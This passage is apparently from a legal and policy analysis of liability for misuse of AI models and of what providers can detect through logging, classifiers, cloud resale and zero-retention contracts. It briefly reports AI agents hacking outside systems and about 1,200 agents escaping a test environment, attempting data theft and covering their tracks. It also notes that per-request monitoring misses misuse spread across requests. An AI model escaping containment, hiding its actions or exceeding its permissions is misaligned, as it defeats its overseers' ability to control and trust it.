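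| Dangerous answers from original model | Dangerous answers from fine-tuned model | Probably liable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | App company |
| 300 | 300 | Model provider |
| 100 | 300 | Both |

The numbers are invented, and such a test would show only where the error came from. Even 300 dangerous answers from the original model might not make it defective if the provider had clearly warned that it was unsuitable for calculating doses. The app company could also be liable in the middle case, because it sold a dangerous app under its own name.

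A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. This would help the model provider in another of Hacker and Holweg's examples, in which a maintenance assistant consults outdated manuals and a worker gets hurt. The error lies in the choice of documents and would probably have occurred with any model.

Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, or if the product was probably not defective when they released it. The second defence is not available if the defect comes from a software update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Changes by others count as within its control if it authorised them. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service may therefore remain responsible for the result, but it has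 a better defence if a customer removed its safeguards without permission. The directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer, though it is not liable for defects in parts it did not change. Hacker and Holweg want "substantial modification" to mean the same here as in the AI Act. That would be simpler for companies, but if courts also adopted the one-third test, most companies that fine-tune a model and pass it on would not count as its manufacturer.

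### Who pays when both companies are liable

If the app company and the model provider are both liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from either. Suppose the damages are €1 million and the app company has only €100,000. The victim can collect the whole €1 million from the provider, which can then seek a contribution from the app company but will recover at most €100,000. The provider bears the risk that its customer cannot pay its share, much as it would under the shortfall rule that Hua and Spier analyse. Unlike that rule, the directive makes the provider pay only if its own model was defective.

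The companies cannot limit the victim's rights by contract, but they can agree on who ultimately pays. A small software company can have its customer waive the right to recover money from it. This helps a start-up that supplies a component, but not a large model provider.

### Losses outside the directive

National law governs most other claims, including those of the adviser's clients. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation when suing over an AI company's fault. Hacker and Holweg think the proposal's later withdrawal leaves a significant gap in enforcement, though they expect national courts to use the AI Act as a guide to how careful a company should have been. Some countries, including Germany, also let victims sue for damages when someone breaks a law that protects individuals. A model provider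 that breached its own duties could then face a lawsuit as well as a fine.

In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it failed to act after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to language models. The client who reported the sham adviser might therefore have a better argument in Germany than under the American *Cox* decision. But Google showed the suggestions to its own users, whereas a model provider could argue that the adviser chose what to send to clients.

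### China's broader definition of a provider

China divides responsibility less sharply. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Under these rules, service providers include anyone who supplies such a service through an API, so a company that sells access to its model and a company that uses that access to build a public website can both be providers. A provider is legally responsible, as the producer, for the content its service generates. If it discovers that a user is using the service to break the law, it must take measures such as warning the user or suspending access, keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

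The Guangzhou Internet Court applied the definition in February 2024. The company that held the Chinese rights to the Japanese superhero Ultraman had sued the operator of a website that generated pictures of the character. The operator had not trained the model but used another company's through an API. The court still treated the operator as a service provider and found that it had not taken reasonable care, partly because it had no complaints system and did not warn users about infringement. The court ordered it to block such pictures and pay 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400.

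The court refused to order the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. Only the model's supplier could have removed it, and the supplier was not a defendant. The decision established that a deployer cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its supplier, but left open how much the supplier would have owed.

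## The American dispute of 2026: shield providers or hold them liable

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and its politicians disagree about whether model providers should be liable at all for other people's misuse of their models. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising providers for such misuse. By early October, two senators, a House Democrat and Florida's attorney general had proposed making AI companies liable more often.

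### What the White House would block

The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence is a four-page list of recommendations to Congress, with no legal force. President Trump ordered it in December 2025 after complaining for months about a patchwork of state laws, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. One sentence deals with misuse, recommending that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as quoted in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. Another recommendation would stop states from regulating AI development, which the administration considers an interstate matter that affects national security.

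The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports the framework. Its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* warns that, without a national framework, the most onerous state policies, mainly from California and New York, will set the terms for everyone. This concern seems fair for misuse penalties in particular, because a provider usually sells the same model in every state and would tend to screen all its customers to satisfy the harshest law.

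States would keep their general laws against fraud and for the protection of children and consumers, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reads this as letting states enforce such laws against AI developers as well as users. But a general law can also punish a supplier for its part in a customer's crime, and the framework does not explain which recommendation would then prevail. Suppose a state wants to act against the provider that served the sham investment adviser. It could do so in several ways:

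- It could pass a law that makes providers pay whenever an adviser uses their models for fraud. The framework would block this.
- It could require providers to check the licences of financial firms, and fine a provider that did not. The provider would be paying for its own omission, so the sentence on third parties should not apply, although the provider might call the requirement a regulation of AI development.
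- It could sue under its ordinary consumer protection law because the provider kept serving the adviser after a client's warning. The law is general, but the penalty arises from somebody else's fraud, so each side could cite part of the framework.

Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, describes the boundary as unclear. For example, a state might require image generators to refuse requests for fake nude pictures of real people. The state would call this a design rule, but a company fined after a user made such a picture would call the fine a penalty for the user's conduct.

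The word "penalize" is also unclear. It certainly covers fines, but it may not cover damages that a victim wins in court. The law firm Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) compares the proposal with Section 230, the 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. It finds the two shields different in form but similar in purpose. Section 230 may not protect a model provider, because the model writes the output itself, whereas the White House's shield would not depend on who wrote it.

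The recommendation restrains only the states. The FTC could still bring a case like the one against Rytr, and Congress could still create a federal penalty. Some in the president's party want one. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The bill would override some state AI laws but allow states to adopt stronger protections than its own, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

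### The gun makers' shield

Jenner & Block compares the White House's proposal with gun manufacturers' legal protection. Since 2005 the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act has barred most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The Act has several exceptions. A victim can still sue a seller that supplied a gun to somebody it should have known was dangerous, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns.

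The second of these exceptions has caused the most argument. In 2019 Connecticut's Supreme Court let families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue the rifle's maker under the state's general consumer protection law over how it had advertised the rifle. The company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to use the same exception against American manufacturers, which it alleged had aided dealers who sold guns to traffickers. Relying on *Taamneh*, the Court found too little in the complaint to show that the manufacturers had taken part in particular unlawful sales.

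An AI shield with an exception for general state laws would probably produce similar disputes. The gun law at least lists its exceptions and states that it covers civil suits, including claims for damages, while the White House's single sentence does neither. If Congress copied the gun law, a provider that carelessly supplied an obvious fraudster might remain liable, but the framework's wording could protect that provider.

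The comparison with gun makers also has limits, because a gun maker has normally lost control of the gun by the time someone commits a crime with it. A provider that hosts its own model still controls it at that point, which makes a complete shield harder to justify.

### Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running code. AI companies had recently admitted that their agents had hacked into outside systems, including government websites. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that people who make such a product recklessly should answer for the damage. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's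 plan would make AI firms liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, and both could face criminal penalties for hacking.

葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives more detail. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it met two conditions:

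- It had not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place.
- It knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

If that account is accurate, the standard for developers is closer to negligence than to the recklessness Hawley described. The difference is especially important because the bill includes criminal penalties, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

The second condition would exclude few advanced models. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that some models have arguably surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nearly every leading provider should therefore know that its agents can hack, and most cases would depend on whether the provider's safeguards were reasonable.

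The bill would change the law considerably. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI because prosecutors must prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. The existing Act also expressly rules out civil claims for negligently designed software, so the bill would have to amend or override that exclusion.

Two incidents raised at the hearing show how the bill relates to deployers. In one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no customer was involved. In the other, a model guided attackers into a water facility's control network, where it attempted more than 2,800 attacks on login credentials. The attackers were the main wrongdoers, and the model's developer would be liable only if it had lacked reasonable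 safeguards.

In both cases the bill would punish a developer for its own carelessness, even though in the second case the harm came through someone else's crime. The bill would not apply to the sham adviser, which deceives its clients without hacking anything.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed a week later with a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

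The White House preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, AI executives signed what Trump called a "morally binding" commitment to certain safety values. It includes the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. A company could accept that principle and still deny responsibility for what its customers do.

### Florida's proposal on aiding and abetting

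Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further on 8 September 2026 and called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots help people commit crimes. He was already investigating OpenAI. The proposal would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) lists the possible consequences as large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's activity in Florida.

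The legal basis is Florida's existing law on aiding and abetting, under which someone who helps or advises a criminal is as guilty as the criminal. Forkast explains that the state would judge the chatbot by its words and actions, and that liability could extend to the companies that own, control, distribute or profit from it.

Under this law, a human helper's guilt depends on intent. Someone who lends a car to a bank robber is guilty only if they meant to help with the robbery. A chatbot's answer does not reveal what anybody at the company intended. If prosecutors could treat a helpful answer as the company's own assistance, the company would be criminally responsible even if none of its staff knew of the crime or had been careless. That would come closer than the Hawley and Murphy bill to punishing a company for someone else's act.

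The phrase "practical control" also fits the AI supply chain poorly. The provider controls the model's design and training, the deployer controls how its customers use it, and both control some of the safety settings. Requiring a company to control all four may mean that nobody qualifies for many products, while requiring control of only one means that both companies qualify for almost every product. A more useful test would be who had the technical ability and legal authority to change the system in the setting where it did harm.

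Florida's proposal would punish AI companies for crimes that other people commit, which the White House's framework opposes. But Uthmeier could answer that the ban on aiding and abetting is a general criminal law that applies to everybody.

### Dividing liability between developer and deployer

Other legislators have tried to decide in advance which company should answer for which failure. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required both developers and deployers of systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers about known risks, and deployers had to assess the effects of their own use. A developer that met its duties would not be penalised for a deployer's carelessness. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act. Colorado's legislature postponed it before it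 took effect.

California has taken a simpler approach. Since January 2026, under a law known as AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Each company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or that another company was more at fault, and the law leaves courts to divide liability among them under ordinary rules.

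The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in Congress in 2025, has separate sections on developers and deployers. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise, and strict liability. Deployers could be liable if they modified the system without authorisation or misused it. A deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent.

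That last rule reverses the order of payment in Hua and Spier's shortfall rule, so the developer pays first and the deployer pays only if the developer cannot be sued or cannot pay. Suppose a clinic uses a medical AI assistant unmodified, and a defect in the assistant injures a patient. The clinic could leave the case if the developer can be sued and can pay. The rule makes sense for defects that only the developer could have fixed, but it would give deployers less reason to test what they buy.

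The bill would treat a dishonest deployer differently, because misuse is a ground for holding the deployer liable. It would also restrict contract terms that unconscionably limit liability, which could threaten clauses like Anthropic's twelve-month cap if a court found them unfair enough. It would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Applying it to past harm would compensate more victims but could not have made anyone more careful at the time.

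The dispute over modified models largely began with California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have made the original developer of a very large model responsible for safety precautions covering versions that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This requirement alarmed companies that release open weights.

In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a bill that would give developers immunity when licensed professionals used their products, but only if the developers had published key design details and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. PYMNTS reports that these disclosures were meant to inform professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. An honest, licensed advisory firm would then pay for the model's errors, on the theory that it knew enough to catch them. The immunity would not cover the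 sham adviser's provider, because the sham adviser has no licence.

The table shows what each of the main measures would do and where it stood in early December 2026. None of the federal proposals appears to have passed either chamber. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Measure | When the provider pays | Own fault or another's act | Status |
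|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Not under state law, if the penalty is for a third party's unlawful conduct | Blocks liability for another's act; unclear where the provider was also at fault | Recommendation to Congress |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Its agent hacks and it lacked reasonable safeguards | Own fault | Announced October 2026 |
| Florida proposal | A chatbot under its practical control aids a crime | Mostly another's act | Needs legislation; next regular session in March 2027 |
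| AI LEAD Act | Its system is defective or lacks a proper warning | Own product | Introduced in 2025 |
| California's AB 316 | As existing law decides, without the autonomy defence | Depends on the claim | In force |

### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, defends negligence against scholarship that mostly prefers stricter rules. Negligence is currently the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. It is also flexible enough to cover cases that product liability might miss because nobody sold a defective product, such as a company's careless use of its own model, poor protection against theft, and giving a powerful but sound model to somebody dangerous.

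The central argument for negligence over strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits their models create. A model that finds software flaws, for instance, protects many people who never pay for it. Ramakrishnan worries that a strictly liable developer would withhold such abilities, much as Hamdani feared that fully liable internet hosts would remove too much content.

On the other side, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. At the September hearing, Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares strict liability to the law on dangerous animals such as tigers, but warns that it could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets.

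The main advantage of strict liability is that it also encourages precautions a court could not identify. To prove negligence, a victim has to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. AI safety research is so new that perhaps nobody knows what the company should have tried.

An example with invented numbers shows what each side stands to gain or lose. Suppose a provider is deciding whether to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. The release would be worth $75 million to the provider, its customers and the people they protect. Without precautions, criminals using the model would cause $50 million of expected harm. Filters costing $2 million would prevent $20 million of that harm. A research programme costing $10 million would prevent another $20 million, but no court would fault the provider for not running it.

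Under negligence, the provider installs the filters, skips the research and releases the model. Under strict liability, its decision depends on how much of the $75 million it receives:

| Provider's share of the benefit | Rule | Provider's choice | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Negligence | Releases with filters | $43 million |
| $15 million | Strict liability | Does not release | $0 |
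| $40 million | Negligence | Releases with filters | $43 million |
| $40 million | Strict liability | Releases with filters and research | $53 million |

The strictly liable provider expects to spend $12 million on both precautions and still pay $10 million for harm, so it needs to receive more than $22 million from the release. Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest when most of the benefit goes to people other than the provider, while Weil's is strongest when the provider keeps much of it and outsiders cannot easily judge which precautions are best. A supporter of strict liability could reply that the government should subsidise useful models directly rather than encourage their release by leaving victims uncompensated.

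Weil wants punitive damages partly because some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a one-in-10,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is $10 million. If the same flaw also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of about $9.9 billion for that accident would make up the difference. A judge or jury would have to estimate a disaster that had not happened, which seems a serious weakness. The argument also barely applies to ordinary fraud, because a large provider can easily pay for the harm.

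Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law has gaps. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer, the developer currently owes nothing, because the consumer has lost only money. Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Ramakrishnan would also have courts let juries infer carelessness from an agent's clearly flawed behaviour alone. This would give the injured person some of the advantages of strict liability, though the developer could still win by showing that it had been careful.

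These changes would help customers of an honest firm whose model lied to them, but they might not help the sham adviser's clients. If the adviser told the assistant that the fund was fictitious and the assistant promoted it anyway, the new duty might apply, because a person who did the same would be committing fraud. But if the adviser told it that the fund was real, a person in its place would have been deceived too.

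Ramakrishnan thinks liability under either rule can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that the government or neutral experts need powers to check developers' work in advance. Another answer is the conditional immunity in the Lummis bill, which would protect developers in exchange for publishing information. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from ARI, an advocacy group that favours responsible innovation, compares liability with this kind of exchange and recommends further work on combining the two.

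### When the deployer commits a deliberate wrong

A provider will often argue that the deployer's crime breaks the chain of causation, so the law should treat the deployer as the only cause of the harm. American courts have reached different results on this argument. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against a company that made ammonium nitrate fertiliser, an ingredient of the bomb. The court regarded the bombing as a separate crime that the company could not reasonably have foreseen.

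Twenty years earlier, Alaska's Supreme Court had decided the opposite in a case about stored explosives. Thieves broke into a storage site and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable despite the thieves' deliberate crime, because thieves destroy evidence often enough that the explosion was not extraordinary.

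In negligence cases, many courts hold that a third party's crime does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its guests' doors without locks cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. By the same reasoning, a provider that should have checked financial firms because some are frauds could not easily argue that a fraud was unforeseeable. OpenAI's own report on fake investment firms would help the clients' lawyers prove that the industry knew of the risk.

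Congress can change this by statute. Under the gun law, if someone commits a crime by deliberately firing a gun and the victim claims that the gun was defective, a court must treat the shooting as the sole legal cause of the injury. A federal AI shield could contain a similar rule. It would protect providers from uncertain lawsuits, but it would also protect a provider whose model lacked an obvious safeguard against the crime that occurred.

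Even without such a rule, the clients would have to prove that they would have lost less if the provider had been careful. The sham adviser took $500,000 in five months. If it could have taken $400,000 by writing its own messages, only $100,000 of the loss depended on access to a model. If a rival provider would also have accepted the adviser, perhaps none of the loss depended on this provider. An individual client could rarely show that they would otherwise have kept their money. A regulator seeking to fine the provider for skipping a check would not need to show this, unless the law required proof that the check would have prevented harm.

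### Relying on contracts

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, favours leaving most of these questions to contract, with limited liability under tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them. The best reason is that the provider and deployer know far more about a particular use than a jury would years later. A hospital could pay extra for testing and an indemnity, while a company that writes birthday cards could accept a cheap service with few promises. The two sides could also change their terms as models improved, without waiting for a court or legislature.

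This works well for an honest deployer with enough bargaining power. A small firm usually has to accept the provider's standard terms, which currently put most of the risk on the customer. The larger objection is that many victims, like the mother whose son put her savings into the sham adviser's fund, have no contract with either company and could not have negotiated one.

Limited tort liability could protect some of these people, but which ones would depend largely on the limits. If tort covered only physical injury, a pedestrian hurt by an AI-controlled delivery robot could sue, but the mother could not. If it also covered financial losses that a provider could have prevented with a reasonable check, courts would again have to decide what a reasonable provider does. Contracts between providers and deployers would then settle who ultimately pays, but only where the deployer could afford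 its share.

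## What a model provider can see and stop

What counts as reasonable care depends on what a provider can find out about a deployer and how it can respond. Both depend on how the deployer gets the model. The deployer may buy access directly from the provider, buy it through a cloud company, sign a contract under which the provider keeps none of its data, or download open weights and run them itself. The table shows what providers can usually see and stop in each case, although contracts and products vary.

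| Channel | Customer's identity | Prompts and outputs | Deployer's business | What the provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Account details, and sometimes verified documents | Logged, often for 30 days | What the customer declares and the traffic suggests | The account, or access to particular models |
| Resale on a cloud company's servers | Cloud company knows | Cloud company may keep them | Little | Has to ask the cloud company to act |
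| Contract to keep no data | As with the provider's own API | Software checks each request, then discards it | What the customer declares | The account |
| Open weights | Unknown | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

### The provider's own API

By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It also keeps the results of its classifiers, programs that label text automatically, for instance as probable fraud. Customers need OpenAI's approval to opt out.

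OpenAI also requires customers to prove who they are before they can use certain products and models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, address, registration or tax number, and intended use, which OpenAI may compare with official records. Individuals may have to show a government ID and take a selfie. But an applicant that fails can keep using whatever it already had access to, so the sham adviser could fail the check and still run its chat assistant on a model that doesn't require one.

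When software flags a conversation, a person may read it. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers open stored conversations, and records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who look for organised misuse using the company's detection tools, public information and tips from outside partners, and who try to identify who is behind the accounts they ban.

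Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. This includes accounts banned for breaching Anthropic's terms or country restrictions, as well as for harmful use. The figure does not separate consumers from businesses, so outsiders cannot tell how many were deployers. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only those it knew enough about to study.

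Providers publish their more striking cases in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and hacking. The cases are good evidence of what Anthropic can find, but because it chose the most notable ones, they are a poor guide to how much it misses.

How much a ban achieves depends on what the customer was using the model for. If the sham adviser's assistant runs on the model, closing the account stops it at once, at least until the adviser finds another supplier. But software a model has already helped write keeps working. One subscriber, probably a consultant, used Anthropic's model Claude to help build a surveillance platform, covering about 25 million SIM cards, for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform ran on other models on local computers, so Anthropic's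 ban ended the design help but didn't affect the platform.

Some banned customers also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, and the operator had access again within days.

### Resale through a cloud company

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells many companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS runs the models on its own servers, which the model providers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

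AWS therefore does the monitoring. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and that AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. It does not share this retained traffic with the model's provider. AWS can question a customer it suspects of a violation, and can suspend one that breaks the rules or does not reply.

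Microsoft similarly does not share its customers' prompts with OpenAI. Its software looks for signs of recurring abuse, and Microsoft's employees may then read a sample of the customer's traffic. Approved customers can turn off human review and the storage of their traffic, but Microsoft may still run automated checks. If those checks find severe abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

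A cloud company that resells a model does not always see the traffic. Claude models sold through Microsoft run on Anthropic's infrastructure, according to an answer on Microsoft's Q&A site, so Anthropic processes the prompts itself.

If a customer used an OpenAI model through Microsoft to commit fraud, a fine on OpenAI would penalise a company that could not read the messages. OpenAI could use its contract to press Microsoft to monitor customers more closely, but it would be simpler for a legislature to put that duty on whichever company runs the model and can suspend the customer.

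### Contracts to keep no data

Banks, hospitals and law firms often do not want a supplier to store what they type. Providers offer some of them "zero data retention", which means they process each request and then discard the text. Under such contracts, Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results, and OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

The weakness of these contracts is that the software checks one request at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Anthropic gave the same reason for the 30-day retention rule it introduced in June 2026 for its strongest models on every platform.

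TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention requirement. Anthropic has since offered eligible businesses a temporary exemption for their internal applications. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* links the change to pushback from business customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default retention period, so "drops" in the CX Today title is too strong.

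OpenAI and Anthropic are both building systems that can examine many requests together without letting their staff read them. In OpenAI's version, the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or that only the customer can decrypt. Software scans the text and reports to OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem. Anthropic released a public beta of its version in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this version produces case summaries for the customer's security team that contain no prompts or responses. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the cloud company operates the safeguards.

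This should work well for an honest bank with a rogue employee or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, because the bank wants to know about the problem. It is less promising when the customer is the wrongdoer. The fraudster behind the sham adviser would be its "security team" and would control the stored conversations. The provider would have to decide whether to close the account based on a category and a severity rating. OpenAI would let customers share their text in order to appeal, but a fraudster would select text that helped their case.

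### Open weights

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on a 2024 workshop the non-profit held with the software company GitHub, notes that people can run many open models on fairly cheap hardware. The provider then has no account to inspect or close, so it has to take its precautions before release. It can filter its training data, test the model and publish a licence that forbids harmful uses, although the licence is hard to enforce.

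Other companies keep some control. A business that runs an open model for paying customers can monitor them much as an API provider does. To address fake intimate images, for example, Partnership on AI suggests that hosting sites could act against models tailored to produce them, and app developers could add detection and a way for users to report abuse.

Penalising the original provider for what its users do could therefore affect only the decisions it makes before release, including whether to release the weights at all.

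### One violator in a thousand accounts

Even with full access to the traffic, a provider has to pick out a few violators from among many lawful customers. Suppose it has one million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to violators, and its detector catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It would flag 950 violators and 9,990 lawful accounts. Closing every flagged account would cut off more than ten lawful customers for each violator.

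A second review can improve this considerably. Suppose a person spends half an hour on each flagged account, confirms 90% of the violators and wrongly confirms 5% of the lawful accounts:

| | Detector alone | Detector and human review |
|---|---|---|
| Violators whose accounts the provider closes | 950 | 855 |
| Lawful accounts it closes | 9,990 | About 500 |
| Violators as a share of closed accounts | 9% | 63% |
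| Violators it misses | 50 | 145 |

At $60 an hour, the 10,940 reviews cost $328,200, or about $35 for each lawful customer they clear. They also miss another 95 violators, and reviewers have to read private messages from nearly 10,000 customers who did nothing wrong. A second classifier would be cheaper and more private, but if it looked at the same text, it would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A reviewer who can check a company register or ask the customer for an explanation has information the first classifier lacked.

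A provider that must pay for all the harm violators cause may not want to review flagged accounts. Suppose each violator would cause $20,000 of harm and each account earns the provider $50. A review costs $30 and, on average, saves $43 of earnings from lawful customers. But it also clears a few violators, which adds about $174 in expected penalties. The provider does better to close every flagged account without review.

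The same detector is much more useful if the provider already knows something about its customers. Suppose that 50,000 of the accounts belong to firms that offer financial advice, and that these include 500 of the violators. Applied only to this group, the detector flags 475 violators and 495 lawful firms, so nearly half of the flagged accounts belong to violators. To match that share across all one million accounts, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. But by checking only this group, the provider would miss the 500 violators outside it, including any fraudsters who lied about their business.

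Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how often real bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is more than one in ten of the appeals but only about one in 270 of all bans in the period. The true error rate is probably between the two, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal but not all of them will.

### Wrongs that the traffic does not show

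Detectors work best when the text or image itself shows the wrongdoing, as in a request to write malware that encrypts a hospital's files. Known images of child sexual abuse are even easier to detect, because software can compare a file with a database of digital fingerprints. This method produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

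AWS warns that automatic safeguards cannot tell malicious intent from a legitimate business need, such as police analysts reviewing threats or health workers processing notes about a patient in crisis.

Sometimes a provider can recognise misuse only by looking at a customer's whole account. A Chinese studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, though it advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented people talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Investigators probably found evidence in the studio's app-building work that was missing from the chats.

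In another case, a buyer in Moscow used Claude to request quotations, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Each request seemed ordinary, but the buyer also used Claude to write briefings to a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A system that checked one request at a time might have caught the briefings, but it could not have connected them with the orders.

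An unlawful hiring tool may leave the provider with even less evidence. Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applications and interviews 30% of the men but 18% of the women. The provider sees the CVs and scores. It may not know the applicants' sex or whom the employer interviewed, and it cannot tell whether the difference has a lawful explanation. The employer could find most of this in its own records, and a regulator could demand those records.

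Unlicensed financial advice is also hard to recognise from the text, because a recommendation to buy a fund reads the same whether or not a licensed adviser has reviewed it. The provider can, however, look up the licence. If providers were penalised for wrongs they could not detect from the traffic or with a simple check, they could do little except refuse whole kinds of business.

For some capabilities, providers already check who the customer is as well as what they send. In biology, the same question can come from somebody developing a vaccine or somebody developing a weapon. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably allow one and block the other, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. It also restricts its Mythos models to approved partners and sells Fable, the version with more safeguards, to the public.

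### The incentive not to look

Under a knowledge standard, a provider that stores no data is harder to accuse of knowing about misuse. In the earlier example, a client reports the sham adviser at the end of the third month. A provider with ordinary 30-day logs could read the adviser's recent messages and might well find more forged statements. If the provider had agreed to keep no data, it would have at most some classifier results, and the client's lawyers would struggle to prove what it could have noticed earlier.

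A provider that looks at less of its customers' content may attract customers as well as reduce its legal risk. When OpenAI announced its new system in August 2026, it pointed out that some recent models required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and promised to continue offering zero retention.

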